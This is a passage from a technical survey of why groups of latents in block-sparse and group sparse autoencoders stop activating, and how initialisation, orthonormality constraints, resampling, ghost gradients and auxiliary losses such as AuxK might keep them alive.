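The additive decoding gives the best evidence that starvation wasn't the main problem. Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's learned subspaces but ignored the responsibilities. For each activation, they picked the few subspaces that fitted best and used least squares to fit their coordinates jointly. This raised the $R^2$ from 0.38 to 0.88, so the components must have learned most of the features already. However, the procedure could include a short period of further training as a block-sparse model, which may explain part of the improvement. Fel and colleagues also stress that additive decoding is a heuristic,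 since it contradicts the mixture's assumption that one component produced each activation.

SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, is closer to an additive dictionary than its name suggests. According to Fel and colleagues, it maps the activation to a larger set of values and applies a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values. It then divides the result among experts and compresses each expert's share to a few coordinates. The gate ranks experts by the norm of their coordinates across the whole batch, rather than separately for each input, and keeps those with the largest norms. Several experts can be active at once, and the decoder combines their outputs.

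Batch-level ranking compares each expert with experts on other inputs as well as those on the same input. An input with large norms can take many of the available places, so an expert whose feature appears mostly on inputs with small norms might rarely be active. Fel and colleagues don't describe a balancing loss or any measure of dead experts for SMixAE, so it is unclear how often this happens.

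They report that Francel had already noted the method's failure on this synthetic task. They repaired it by removing the LeakyReLU and selecting a fixed number of experts for each input, which brought SMixAE close to their own vanilla model. Since they give a score only for the two changes together, we can't tell which mattered more. Selecting a fixed number of experts also suits this test well because every synthetic activation contains exactly four features. On real data, where the number of features probably varies, ranking across the batch could be an advantage.

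Mixtures may also do better on real activations than on these sums. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the 32,000-component mixtures had a lower reconstruction error than published SAEs at two of the four layers. At Gemma's layer 18, the mean squared error was 4.48 for the mixture and 4.60 for the SAE. At Llama's layer 8, it was 0.004 for the mixture and 0.023 for the SAE, but the SAE may have fitted that layer badly, since K-means centres alone reached 0.005.

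Among 670 components from the mid-sized mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. Shafran and colleagues see this as evidence that complex concepts extend over several regions. If the activations were sums of features, however, a mixture would need separate components for different combinations of features, so some of these neighbours could instead represent the same feature combined with different ones.

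## Can initialisation and constraints prevent dead groups?

Initialisation and constraints can probably prevent most dead groups, although nearly all the measurements come from dictionaries of single latents. Good initialisation gives each group a chance to activate before others dominate, and constraints on the weights can then keep the groups' scales comparable. Neither gives a group any gradient once it has stopped activating.

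### Matching the encoder to the decoder

Fel and colleagues initialise each group's encoder in their vanilla block-sparse featurizer as the transpose of its decoder, scaled so that group norms have the right order of magnitude. Throughout training, they keep each decoder block in a unit ball, $\lVert D_g\rVert_F \le 1$, but let the encoder move away from the decoder's transpose.

The transpose makes a group's norm a measure of its usefulness. With $W_g = sD_g^\top$ and zero bias, the group's contribution and its overlap with the activation are

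$$z_gD_g = s\,xD_g^\top D_g, \qquad (z_gD_g)\cdot x = s\,\lVert xD_g^\top\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The groups with the largest norms therefore have the contributions that point most strongly towards $x$. If the encoders and decoders were unrelated, contributions would point away from $x$ as often as towards it, and the gate would pick groups that add noise. Wang and colleagues cite *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* as evidence that matching encoders to decoders is crucial for keeping single latents alive.

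The factor $s$ matters because the unit ball limits each of a group's $b$ directions to a length of at most $1/\sqrt{b}$ when the directions are perpendicular and equally long. With $s = 1$, such a group contributes only $1/b$ of the activation's projection onto its subspace, or a sixteenth at $b = 16$. Groups that start too small grow when they are selected and then keep other groups from being selected, as in the earlier example of groups A and B. Setting $s = b$ restores the full projection.

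When several groups are active, their contributions overlap and the best factor is somewhat lower. For one setting that Fel and colleagues trained, with 8,192 groups of three and 32 active, the best common factor is about $0.62b$, assuming random groups and activations spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Starting at $s = b$ would be about 1.6 times too large. This is safer than starting too small, because the winning groups then shrink and other groups can be selected.

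Fel and colleagues say this initialisation removes most dead blocks "without auxiliary losses", but they give no count. The same appendix section also says all three variants share an objective that includes a block auxiliary loss. Chang and Krutsylo describe the released vanilla code as training on reconstruction alone, which fits the claim but doesn't show which objective was used to train the published dictionaries.

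The synthetic results also don't show whether initialisation and constraints prevent dead groups. Fel and colleagues used an auxiliary loss in those experiments only when a method prescribed one. Their best vanilla dictionary had 256 groups for 128 features, so half the groups could have died without lowering the recovery score.

The evidence about starting scale is better for transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a network layer's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two training pipelines for single-latent transcoders. The TopK pipeline gives every latent an initial encoder norm of about 0.58, regardless of dictionary size. In the JumpReLU pipeline, the norm shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it would be about 0.03 for a million latents on the language model Gemma 3 4B.

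The TopK pipeline kept essentially all of its million latents active. In the JumpReLU pipeline, all the latents that correspond to one of the layer's own neurons survived, but 66% of the others ended up with a decoder norm below 0.1. The paper attributes the deaths to the combination of a small initialisation and a sparsity penalty. The pipelines also use different activation functions, so we can't tell how much the small initialisation alone contributed.

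### Constraints that hold the scale in place

Training can undo a correct initialisation if some groups shrink their coordinates and lengthen their decoders. The unit ball limits this, but groups can still need different coordinate norms to make the same contribution. A group that uses only one direction can give it a length of 1, so a contribution of length $a$ needs coordinates of norm $a$. If a group spreads its decoder evenly over $b$ perpendicular directions, the same contribution needs coordinates of norm $a\sqrt{b}$. At $b = 3$, the norm gate would favour the second group by a factor of 1.73, even though both contribute equally. This bias at least favours groups that use all their dimensions.

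The Grassmannian variant leaves much less room for such differences because its encoder is tied and its directions are orthonormal. A group's norm is $\gamma\,\lVert xD_g^\top\rVert$, the length of the activation's projection onto the group's subspace times a learned multiplier $\gamma$ shared by all groups. The norm can be small because the subspace is poorly aligned with the activation, but not because the group's own weights have shrunk.

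Fel and colleagues restore orthonormality with a QR decomposition, which replaces a group's directions with perpendicular ones of length 1 that span the same subspace. They found that doing this every 20 steps is enough because the groups drift slowly. This is consistent with a rough calculation. At their peak learning rate of 0.0001, 20 Adam steps in the same direction would change the length of a direction in 768 dimensions by about 4%. By the earlier scale calculation, a three-dimensional group that shrank by 4% would pass the gate on about 1.4% of inputs instead of 2%, until the next decomposition restored it. According to Chang and Krutsylo, the released code applies the decomposition more often, every time it uses the decoder.

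Orthonormality would also block the shrinkage that Dalili and Mahdavi's singular-value penalty can cause. Every group's combined encoder and decoder would have $b$ singular values equal to $\gamma$, so the penalty could only lower $\gamma$, which all groups share. But the penalty could then no longer adapt individual groups to simpler features.

Equal weights still don't prevent groups from dying when the average activation is large or the data is low-dimensional. A group that dies for either reason keeps its full length but never turns towards the data.

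Jerpelea and Ananthram's crosscoder has only one dead block, which is encouraging because their work builds on the Grassmannian variant. But they tested removing the auxiliary loss, which suggests that they normally train with one, so the low count may be due as much to that loss as to orthonormality.

### Starting where the data vary

Initialisation can also choose the groups' directions. Wang and colleagues developed active-subspace initialisation for attention outputs, whose effective rank is only about 60% of the available dimensions. They subtract the average activation, find the directions of greatest variance with a singular value decomposition, and collect the top $r$ of them as the columns of $V_r$. They then project a random decoder onto those directions and copy it to the encoder:

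$$D \leftarrow D\,V_rV_r^\top, \qquad W = D^\top .$$

They usually chose $r = 768$ out of 4,096 dimensions, well below the effective rank of about 2,500, although anything from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably. The table shows how many of 32,768 latents were dead (inactive over 10 million tokens) after training on attention outputs.

| Model and layer | Ordinary start | Ordinary start with auxiliary loss | Active-subspace start |
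|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

Active-subspace initialisation removed most dead latents in all five cases, but the auxiliary loss left fewer in three of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initialisation did badly at layer 7 because that layer's effective rank is lower and they had kept $r$ fixed. Even at layer 7, the initialisation gave the lowest reconstruction error.

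Starting in a random subspace of the same size produced more dead latents and worsened both reconstruction and the language model's loss. The benefit therefore depends on choosing directions in which the data vary, not just on using fewer dimensions. The method made little difference on the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs), which fills more of the space. Wang and colleagues still consider it unresolved whether low rank causes dead latents, because competition between latents or training dynamics could be involved.

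The extra live latents seem to be of ordinary quality. In a blinded rating of 50 latents from each kind of dictionary, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how consistent their meanings were.

### What SparseAdam contributes

Wang and colleagues reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of one million latents on Llama-3.1-8B. They needed both the new initialisation and a different optimiser, SparseAdam. At that size, the new initialisation alone left more dead latents than the auxiliary loss did.

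Standard Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and updates these averages even when a latent is inactive. Wang and colleagues blame the stale averages for disproportionately large weight updates when the latent activates again.

The size of the effect follows from their Adam settings. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, which keeps 90% of its value at each step, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which keeps 99.9%. After thousands of inactive steps, both averages are close to zero. A new gradient $g$ sets them to $0.1g$ and $0.001g^2$, so the weight moves by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 times the learning rate. The gradient average keeps moving the weight in the same direction after the latent becomes inactive again, so one activation moves it by about 32 times the learning rate in total. At their learning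 rate of 0.00004, that is about 8% of a typical weight in a latent of length 1.

SparseAdam changes a latent's weights and running averages only when the latent is active, so one activation produces one step. This should suit a norm gate, since a single Adam jump would disturb all $b$ directions in a group. But with a penalty on every group's weights, like Dalili and Mahdavi's, SparseAdam would help only if the penalty were limited to active groups.

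### What the group version would be

Wang and colleagues tested units that each have a single direction. To see what groups might gain, let the centred activations have variances $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ along their principal directions. The average energy that a group of $b$ random orthonormal directions captures is

$$\frac{b}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i \ \text{ in the whole space}, \qquad \frac{b}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\lambda_i \ \text{ within the top } r \text{ directions}.$$

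If the top $r$ directions hold all the variance, the second figure is $d/r$ times the first. For $r = 0.6d$, this energy ratio is 1.67, so norms are about 1.29 times larger. If those directions hold only 95% of the variance, the energy ratio falls to 1.58. The ratio is the same for every group size, but by the earlier scale calculation, the same gain in norm helps a larger group more at the gate.

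The groups need rescaling after projection to get this gain. Projecting a direction onto the active subspace shortens it, here to 77% of its length, but doesn't change its dot product with activations in that subspace. The norm rises when the direction is scaled back to length 1. The decoder benefits even before rescaling, because a random group puts about 40% of its contribution's energy into dimensions where the data don't vary, and all of that is error.

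If every group gains equally, the groups' ranking before training hardly changes. The advantage comes later, because a group that starts in the right subspace is not as far behind the groups that train first.

A group version for centred activations could therefore use

$$D_g = Q_gV_r^\top, \qquad W_g = sD_g^\top ,$$

where $Q_g$ is a random $b \times r$ matrix with orthonormal rows. This fits the Grassmannian variant directly, with $s = \gamma$. The vanilla variant would also divide $D_g$ by $\sqrt{b}$ to fit the unit ball, and choose $s$ as described above.

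The best subspace dimension $r$ may be larger for groups than for single latents. Wang and colleagues used a 768-dimensional subspace for 50 active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 dictionary activates 20 groups of six, or 120 coordinates. Taking the same fraction of GPT-2's 768 dimensions as Wang and colleagues took of their model's would give $r = 144$. Almost any 20 groups would then span most of the subspace, so the gate would have little basis for selecting one set over another. GPT-2's middle-layer attention outputs have an effective rank of 515, and 20 groups would span much less of a subspace of about that size.

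A large number of active coordinates could also undo the initialisation. Wang and colleagues' method failed when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number. They found that latents drift out of the active subspace if the number of active latents stays at roughly half the number of dimensions for long. This is probably because so many latents quickly reconstruct the main directions, and the remaining error lies mostly outside those directions. Fel and colleagues' largest configurations have 384 active coordinates in 768 dimensions, which is also half, so the benefit of initialisation might not last in those configurations.

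Chang and Krutsylo have come closest to testing such a start on groups. They initialised one twelve-dimensional group for each of 75 object categories, using the leading directions of image patches that show the object, and left the rest of their 4,096 groups random. After training on reconstruction alone, selected groups picked out object patches with an average precision of 68.6%, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary start. Explained variance was slightly lower, at 79.6% compared with 80.4%.

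The effect of a group's starting subspace can therefore last more than 10,000 training steps. But the comparison didn't cover dead groups, and about 98% of the groups started from random subspaces.

Wang and colleagues also tried set-by-set initialisation on Lorsa, which replaces a model's attention heads with many sparse ones. They divided 32,768 sparse heads into 32 sets, one for each original head, and initialised each set in the subspace that its original head used. This sharply reduced the number of dead heads, although the sparse heads still switch on and off independently.

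No published experiment appears to have compared random and active-subspace initialisation for a whole dictionary of groups. Attention outputs would be the natural place to test this, with a random subspace of the same size as a control and the number of entirely dead groups as the measure.

### Groups that join two modalities

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, reduced dead latents with a different kind of group. (The ICLR 2026 version is called *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders*.) They trained SAEs on paired embeddings, such as an image and its caption, from models that place both in a common space. Ordinary SAEs tend to use separate latents for images and text. To discourage this, they added the penalty

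$$\lambda\sum_i \sqrt{z_{x,i}^2 + z_{y,i}^2},$$

where $z_{x,i}$ and $z_{y,i}$ are the values of latent $i$ on the two members of a pair. If the image and caption each activate a different latent with value 1, the sum is 2. If they activate the same latent, it is only $\sqrt{2}$.

They also hid a random selection of latents before the TopK step, using the same selection for both members of a pair. The table shows how many latents were inactive on all 10,000 validation pairs.

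| Embedding model and training data | Ordinary SAE | With group penalty | With penalty and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 5,258 (43%) | 2,278 (19%) | 1,875 (15%) |
| AIMv2, CC3M | 9,673 (79%) | 8,339 (68%) | 7,977 (65%) |
| CLIP, MS COCO | 58 (0.7%) | 39 (0.5%) | 45 (0.5%) |

The combination removed nearly two-thirds of the dead latents for SigLIP2 but less than a fifth for AIMv2. With only 10,000 pairs, some latents that represent rare features may have counted as dead.

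These results support the case for group dictionaries only indirectly. Each latent has a single decoder direction, and a "group" is that latent's values on two inputs, an image and a caption. TopK selects individual latents separately for each input. No gate switches several directions together, so the experiment doesn't test whether a subspace of one activation space can be kept alive.

The penalty also acts only on latents that pass the TopK step, so it gives no gradient to a latent that is inactive on both inputs. It probably helps by changing which latents the active features use.

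Masking would be easier to transfer because a group dictionary could hide whole groups before applying the norm gate. It would mainly help groups that narrowly miss selection, and a group whose norm is far below the cutoff would still almost never train. With 32 places and a 20% chance of hiding each unit, as in Kaushik and colleagues' main CLIP experiment, the unit ranked 40th gets a place more than 40% of the time, while the unit ranked 50th gets one less than 1% of the time.

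## Can resampling, ghost gradients or auxiliary losses revive a dead group?

All three remedies can be adapted to groups, but researchers seem to have tried only auxiliary losses. These probably revive groups whose norms are already close to the gate's cutoff. A group far below the cutoff can stay dead under both published versions of the loss, and no experiment has compared the two.

### Restarting a group from its errors

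In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced resampling in *Towards Monosemanticity*. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they sampled an input with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on it. They scaled this input to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction. They set the latent's encoder vector to the same direction, at a fifth of the average encoder length among live latents, so that the latent would activate only weakly at first. They also set its encoder bias to zero and cleared the optimiser's running averages for the changed weights.

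Anthropic later dropped the method. Its April 2024 training recipe initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose and gradually raised the sparsity penalty. With this recipe and no resampling, fewer than 1% of latents died.

Copying one input into a whole group would fail. If all $b$ decoder directions equal a vector $d$ and all $b$ encoder directions are equal too, the group's coordinates all have the same value $a$. When the group is active, the gradients for its $j$-th directions are

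$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_{g,j}} = -2a\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{g,j}} = -2\,(r\cdot d)\,x^\top ,$$

which do not depend on $j$. Every copy gets the same update, so the copies stay identical however long training continues, and the group never covers more than a line. The group also contributes $ab\,d$ to the reconstruction. An encoder scale that suits one latent would therefore make a six-dimensional group's contribution six times too large.

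A restart needs $b$ distinct directions. A principal component analysis (PCA) of similar residuals could supply them. Draw one badly reconstructed input as before, collect the $m$ residuals that point most nearly along the same line as its residual, and compute

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} r_n^\top r_n .$$

The $b$ eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues span the new group's subspace and become the rows of a matrix $V$. The formula for $C$ doesn't subtract the mean, because a group's subspace always passes through the origin. It uses residuals instead of the inputs that Bricken and colleagues copied, since a PCA of the inputs would mostly find directions that the active groups already cover.

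The size of the neighbourhood matters. If a dictionary misses a circle completely, the residuals lie on that circle. Residuals within 30° of the first one have 91% of their energy along one axis and 9% along the other, and noise could easily hide the second axis. Widening the neighbourhood to 60° raises the second axis's share to 29%, but a wider neighbourhood is more likely to include residuals from other features.

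The original encoder scale would not work either. Bricken and colleagues' SAE used a ReLU, so a weak latent could still activate whenever its score was positive. A norm gate would almost never select a group at a fifth of the usual scale, and the restarted group would soon be dead again. It is safer to set the scale from the gate itself. Let $\tau(x)$ be the smallest norm that the gate accepts on input $x$, and let $\rho$ be the firing rate that the new group should have. Then use

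$$W_g = sV^\top, \qquad s = \frac{1}{Q_{1-\rho}\big(\lVert xV^\top\rVert / \tau(x)\big)} ,$$

where $Q_{1-\rho}$ is the value that the ratio exceeds on a fraction $\rho$ of a sample of inputs. If the ratio exceeds 0.8 on the desired fraction, $s$ is 1.25. This adjusts for $b$ automatically, because $\lVert xV^\top\rVert$ includes all $b$ coordinates.

The decoder can then have its own scale, $D_g = cV$, with $c$ chosen by least squares to fit the residuals on the inputs that the group would win. Changing $c$ affects the size of the contribution but not the ranking. This works in Fel and colleagues' vanilla variant if $c \le 1/\sqrt{b}$, which keeps $D_g$ in the unit ball. Dalili and Mahdavi fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so $s$ would have to set both the ranking and the size of the contribution. In the Grassmannian variant all groups share one scale, so a restart can only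 choose new directions.

Restarting many groups at once would disturb the rest of the dictionary, because the gate fixes the number of active groups. In a dictionary with 4,096 groups and 20 active, 1,000 restarted groups with the average firing rate would, on average, displace 4.9 of the 20 groups that would otherwise be active. Restarting them in small batches, or aiming for a lower firing rate, would limit the disturbance. A soft threshold doesn't fix the number of active groups, but the restart would also have to reset each group's learned threshold, which may be why the group died.

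The same idea extends to mixtures and experts. An unused mixture component could take its centre from a poorly fitted activation and its loadings from a PCA of the surrounding activations, this time with their average subtracted because the component has its own centre. Its weight $\pi_j$ would also need raising. For a routed expert, the restart would have to change the router's weights for that expert as well as its latents, because otherwise the router would still send it no inputs.

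There seem to be no published tests of resampling on whole groups. A useful test would measure the effective rank of the restarted groups as well as how many stay active, since a group restarted from a single direction could stay active but still have low effective rank.

### Ghost gradients without a negative side

Jermyn and Templeton proposed ghost gradients in Anthropic's January 2024 research updates as an improvement on resampling. They ran the SAE a second time with only the dead latents and replaced the ReLU with an exponential. A latent with a score of −3 then has a value of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, instead of zero, so it receives a gradient. They scaled the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual and added a loss for how far it was from the residual. They scaled this loss to the size of the main one and treated both scale factors as constants when computing gradients.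 The April 2024 recipe that made resampling unnecessary also dropped ghost gradients.

The exponential makes sense for a latent because a negative score means the latent is off, and raising the score brings it closer to activating. The sign of a group's coordinate doesn't indicate whether the group is active. A coordinate of −3 adds as much to the norm as a coordinate of 3, but the exponential would turn −3 into 0.05 and 3 into 20.

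The result would also depend on the choice of axes within the group, which is arbitrary. A group with coordinates $(3, -3)$ would get ghost values of $(20.1, 0.05)$, which point almost entirely along the first axis. If the axes were rotated by 45°, the same point would have coordinates $(4.24, 0)$ and ghost values of $(69.4, 1)$. The same group would therefore produce outputs that point in different directions in activation space.

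A substitute should leave the direction of the coordinates alone and change only their length. The simplest choice, $e^{n_g}u_g$, where $n_g$ is the norm and $u_g$ the direction, breaks down near zero because the direction is undefined there. Multiplying the coordinates themselves by an exponential avoids this:

$$\tilde z_g = e^{\,n_g - \tau(x)}\, z_g, \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde z_g}{\partial z_g} = e^{\,n_g-\tau(x)}\big(I + n_g\, u_g^\top u_g\big),$$

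with the cutoff $\tau(x)$ treated as a constant. All $b$ directions now receive a gradient, and the gradient along $u_g$ is $1 + n_g$ times as strong as in the others. The sum of $\tilde z_g D_g$ over the dead groups would replace the dead latents' output in the original procedure.

With a cutoff of 4, a dead group with a norm of 3.9 has a weight of 0.90, and one with a norm of 0.5 has 0.03. Groups just below the cutoff would therefore get most of the weight, much as the original exponential gave more weight to latents with scores just below zero.

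This substitute is untested, and it may not be the first thing to test. Ghost gradients needed another function to produce a gradient because a ReLU sets negative scores to zero. A group that the norm gate rejects still has non-zero coordinates, which an auxiliary loss can use directly. Compared with that loss, the exponential only adds a gradual weighting by distance from the cutoff.

### From dead latents to dead groups

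*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced an auxiliary loss called AuxK. For each input, AuxK uses the dead latents with the largest scores, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the residual left by the active latents. The squared error of this second reconstruction is added to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. Only 7% of the latents in the paper's largest SAE, which had 16 million, were dead at the end of training.

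AuxK has outlasted the other two methods. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of 64 TopK SAEs for a recent open-weight language model, uses it with the same 512 latents and the same weight. But in the work on activation outliers, more than 70% of latents died on some models even with fixes of this kind.

To see how the loss can revive a group, let $q$ be the part of the residual that the auxiliary reconstruction still misses, and let $\alpha$ be the weight of the loss. A small gradient step on the encoder and biases changes the squared norm of a selected group on the same input by approximately

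$$\Delta \lVert z_g\rVert^2 \approx 4\eta\alpha\,\big(\lVert x\rVert^2 + 1\big)\,(z_gD_g)\cdot q .$$

A group's norm grows if its contribution points towards the residual. If it points away, the coordinates, which are signed, shrink to zero and then grow with the opposite sign. Growth stops when the contribution fits the residual. The auxiliary loss therefore trains a group to be as large as the residual, while the gate compares it with groups that reconstruct the full activation.

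This gap is wider for groups than for single latents. Write $R^2$ for the explained variance and suppose that the $k$ active units make perpendicular contributions of equal size. Relative to the activation's typical length,

$$\text{each active contribution} = \sqrt{R^2/k}, \qquad \text{the residual} = \sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries keeps ten active groups of six latents and explains 98.8% of the variance. Its residual is about 11% as long as the activation, while an average active group's contribution would be about 31% as long. A dead group that learned to reconstruct the whole residual would therefore contribute only about a third as much as an average active group. With 60 single latents active and the same explained variance, an average active latent's contribution would be about 13% as long as the activation, so a dead latent that learned to reconstruct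 the whole residual would nearly match it.

Real contributions are unequal, so a group can enter the top $k$ with a smaller contribution than the average. The residual also varies, and a dead group is most likely to be selected on inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Once the gate selects it there, the main loss can train it to full size. The calculation still suggests that AuxK will revive groups more slowly when a dictionary already reconstructs well with few active groups. In that case, a dead group may have little left to learn, or it may be needed to take over a feature that other groups have split or merged.

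### Two auxiliary losses that help different groups

Dalili and Mahdavi and Fel and colleagues both describe their auxiliary loss as a version of AuxK. They differ in almost every detail.

| | Dalili and Mahdavi | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Coordinates inactive for 100 steps (GPT-2) or 1,000 steps (Mistral-7B) | All groups outside the top $k$, dead or alive |
| Ranking | Signed value of each coordinate | Norm of each group |
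| Selected per input | Up to 384 coordinates (GPT-2) or 256 (Mistral-7B) | The next $k$ groups |
| Values used | The selected coordinates, with the rest of the group set to zero | All $b$ coordinates of each selected group |
| Target | Residual, held fixed | Residual, with no mention of holding it fixed |
| Weight in the loss | 1 | $1/k$ |

The small example below shows the effect of the first two rows. Each group has two dimensions, and the gate keeps one group. Both auxiliary losses have room for two coordinates, or one whole group.

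| Group | State | Coordinates | Norm | Coordinate rule | Next-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | active on this input | (4.0, 3.0) | 5.00 | not eligible | not eligible |
| B | alive, but inactive here | (2.0, −1.5) | 2.50 | not eligible | selected |
| C | dead | (−1.6, −1.2) | 2.00 | passed over | passed over |
| D | dead | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | first coordinate only | passed over |
| E | dead | (0.7, −0.3) | 0.76 | first coordinate only | passed over |

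Neither rule helps C, the dead group closest to passing the gate. Fel and colleagues' rule picks B, which is already alive. Dalili and Mahdavi's rule ranks C's coordinates last because both are negative, and picks half of D and half of E instead.

Flipping the signs of C's axes in both the encoder and the decoder would make its coordinates $(1.6, 1.2)$. Its norm and contribution would stay the same, but the coordinate rule would select both coordinates. Whether the rule helps a dead group can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. On data that vary evenly around zero, this effect would average out, because a coordinate that is negative on one input is positive on another. With a large average activation, some coordinates could be negative on nearly every input and rarely be selected.

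The problem disappears when few groups are dead, because the loss then includes every dead coordinate, whatever its sign. The 384 coordinates on GPT-2 are enough for up to 64 dead groups of six, and the 256 on Mistral-7B are enough for up to 32 dead groups of eight.

Above them, the rule can help some coordinates of a dead group and not others. Suppose 1,000 of the GPT-2 dictionary's 4,096 groups are dead and their coordinates are independent Gaussian variables of equal scale. The rule then selects 6.4% of the 6,000 dead coordinates, enough to train 64 whole groups. But these coordinates are spread across about 330 groups, usually one per group, and the chance that all six coordinates of a given group are selected is about 7 in 100 million.

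Spreading the auxiliary loss this widely gives more groups some gradient on each input. But the loss trains each direction as though it were a separate latent. If the group later passes the gate, all six directions become active together, including five that the auxiliary reconstruction left out. This could make groups more likely to merge several unrelated features, although nobody seems to have checked.

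The auxiliary loss can also miss groups that are almost dead, because of the length of its window. On GPT-2, once the gate selects a group for a single token, the group's coordinates stop counting as dead and don't receive the auxiliary loss for the next 100 steps. An average group is active on about 2,000 tokens in that time. A group that is active only once every 100 steps would never receive the auxiliary loss and would get almost no training from the main loss.

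Fel and colleagues' rule avoids both problems. It trains whole groups, its ranking doesn't depend on the axes, and a group doesn't have to be classified as dead to qualify. But it only reaches groups ranked between $k+1$ and $2k$. In one of their trained settings, with 8,192 groups of three and $k = 32$, that leaves out more than 99% of the groups on every input.

The earlier scale calculation shows that this only slightly raises the chance that a loss applies to a weak group. The table compares the group's chance of entering the top 32, where the main loss applies, with its chance of entering the top 64, where at least one of the two losses applies.

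| Scale of the group's coordinates | Top 32 | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.39% | 0.78% |
| 80% of normal | 0.011% | 0.034% |
| Half of normal | 1.5 in 100 billion | 2.7 in 10 billion |

A group at 80% of the normal scale gets a gradient about three times as often as before. A group at half scale would get one about once in 4 billion inputs, so it effectively stays dead. The rule should therefore be better at preventing weak groups from dying than at reviving long-dead ones. In the Grassmannian variant, groups cannot shrink individually, and the rows for weaker groups apply only to groups whose subspaces lie partly in directions where the data hardly vary.

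The printed formula has a further problem in the group-lasso variant. It builds the auxiliary reconstruction from the group's coordinates $z_g$, which in this variant are taken after the soft-threshold and are therefore exactly zero for every inactive group. As printed, the auxiliary loss could not help any of these groups. Using the coordinates before the threshold would fix this, and the released code may already do so.

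Holding the residual fixed matters because the residual depends on the active groups. If gradients can flow through it, the auxiliary loss also trains the active groups to leave errors that the other groups can reconstruct. Dalili and Mahdavi prevent this, and Fel and colleagues' weight of $1/k$ would at least keep the effect small.

A rule that combined the better half of each design would consider only dead groups, rank them by norm and use all their coordinates:

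$$L_{\mathrm{aux}} = \Big\lVert r - \sum_{g \in T(x)} z_g D_g \Big\rVert^2, \qquad T(x) = \text{the } k_{\mathrm{aux}} \text{ dead groups with the largest } \lVert z_g\rVert_2 .$$

It would select group C in the example. Ranking by norm could still favour the same dead groups on every input, especially if the average activation is large. Picking dead groups at random would train all of them. If 64 of 1,000 dead groups were picked for each token, each group would train on about 260 of the 4,096 tokens in a batch, whatever its norm.

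### Dead blocks in trained dictionaries

The most encouraging count comes from Jerpelea and Ananthram's crosscoder, which had one dead block out of 8,192. It isn't clear whether the auxiliary loss AuxK is the reason. Their printed objective for the crosscoder contains only the two models' reconstruction errors, but they may have used AuxK and left it out of the formula. Their printed objective for single-model dictionaries also has no auxiliary term, yet they report an experiment that removed AuxK from those dictionaries. They don't report a comparison of the crosscoder with and without AuxK, which would settle the question.

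In the test described earlier, removing AuxK had no significant effect on splitting. AuxK was a plausible cause because it trains one block to reconstruct what another has missed. Removing a schedule that gradually changes $k$ during training made no significant difference either. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't say how many blocks died without AuxK, so the result shows only that the loss did not cause splitting.

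Dalili and Mahdavi call their auxiliary loss a stabilisation heuristic. Their detailed evaluations measure feature absorption, effective rank and the overlap between groups, but they don't count dead groups or compare results with and without the loss. On Mistral-7B, the number of dead groups would also depend on when they were counted, because the gate ranks groups across a whole batch during training but uses a fixed norm threshold afterwards, and a group could be dead under only one of these rules.

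A much worse result comes from *bsf_070926* (2026), a model card that an individual user posted on Hugging Face. It describes a vanilla block-sparse featurizer for the language model Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 blocks of 64 dimensions and 16 active per token. It was trained on reconstruction error alone, with no auxiliary loss. After about 100 million tokens, only 362 blocks were live and 91% were dead. About eight blocks were active on nearly every token, filling half of the 16 active slots and carrying about half of the energy.

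The card doesn't state the window for this count, but it may not matter much. Ninety percent of the live blocks were active on at least 0.16% of tokens. If many of the blocks counted as dead were only rarely active, we would expect more of the live ones to be rarely active too.

Block size may help explain the result. Under the earlier scale calculation, a 64-dimensional block with coordinates 20% smaller than normal would pass this gate about 3 times in a billion inputs, so it would probably never be active in 100 million tokens. Blocks of three or six dimensions can stay active despite the same reduction. The card also doesn't include how the author initialised the encoder, so the run is not a clean test of Fel and colleagues' claim that a matched start removes most dead blocks.

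Two days later, the same user trained a second dictionary, *bsf_071226* (2026), which adds an adjustable bias to each block's norm when the gate ranks the blocks. The bias is raised for any block that is active on fewer than one token in 10,000. In this dictionary, 1,927 of 2,048 blocks (94%) were alive. Unlike AuxK, the bias gets a weak block through the gate, so the block trains on the main reconstruction loss with all its coordinates.

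The second dictionary also had half as many blocks, so the bias may not account for all of the large improvement. About 1,700 of the live blocks fired on about one token in 10,000, the rate at which the bias starts to help them. Together they filled only about 0.17 of the 16 places on an average token.

These rare blocks seem to have learned something. In an automated test, a language model wrote a description of each block and then used it to predict where the block would be active. The average accuracy was 0.81 for the second dictionary and 0.72 for the first. Weighting the blocks by how often they were active lowered the second dictionary's accuracy to 0.67, and the author notes that the unweighted average favours rare blocks with clear meanings.

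## Do load-balancing losses carry over from mixture-of-experts models?

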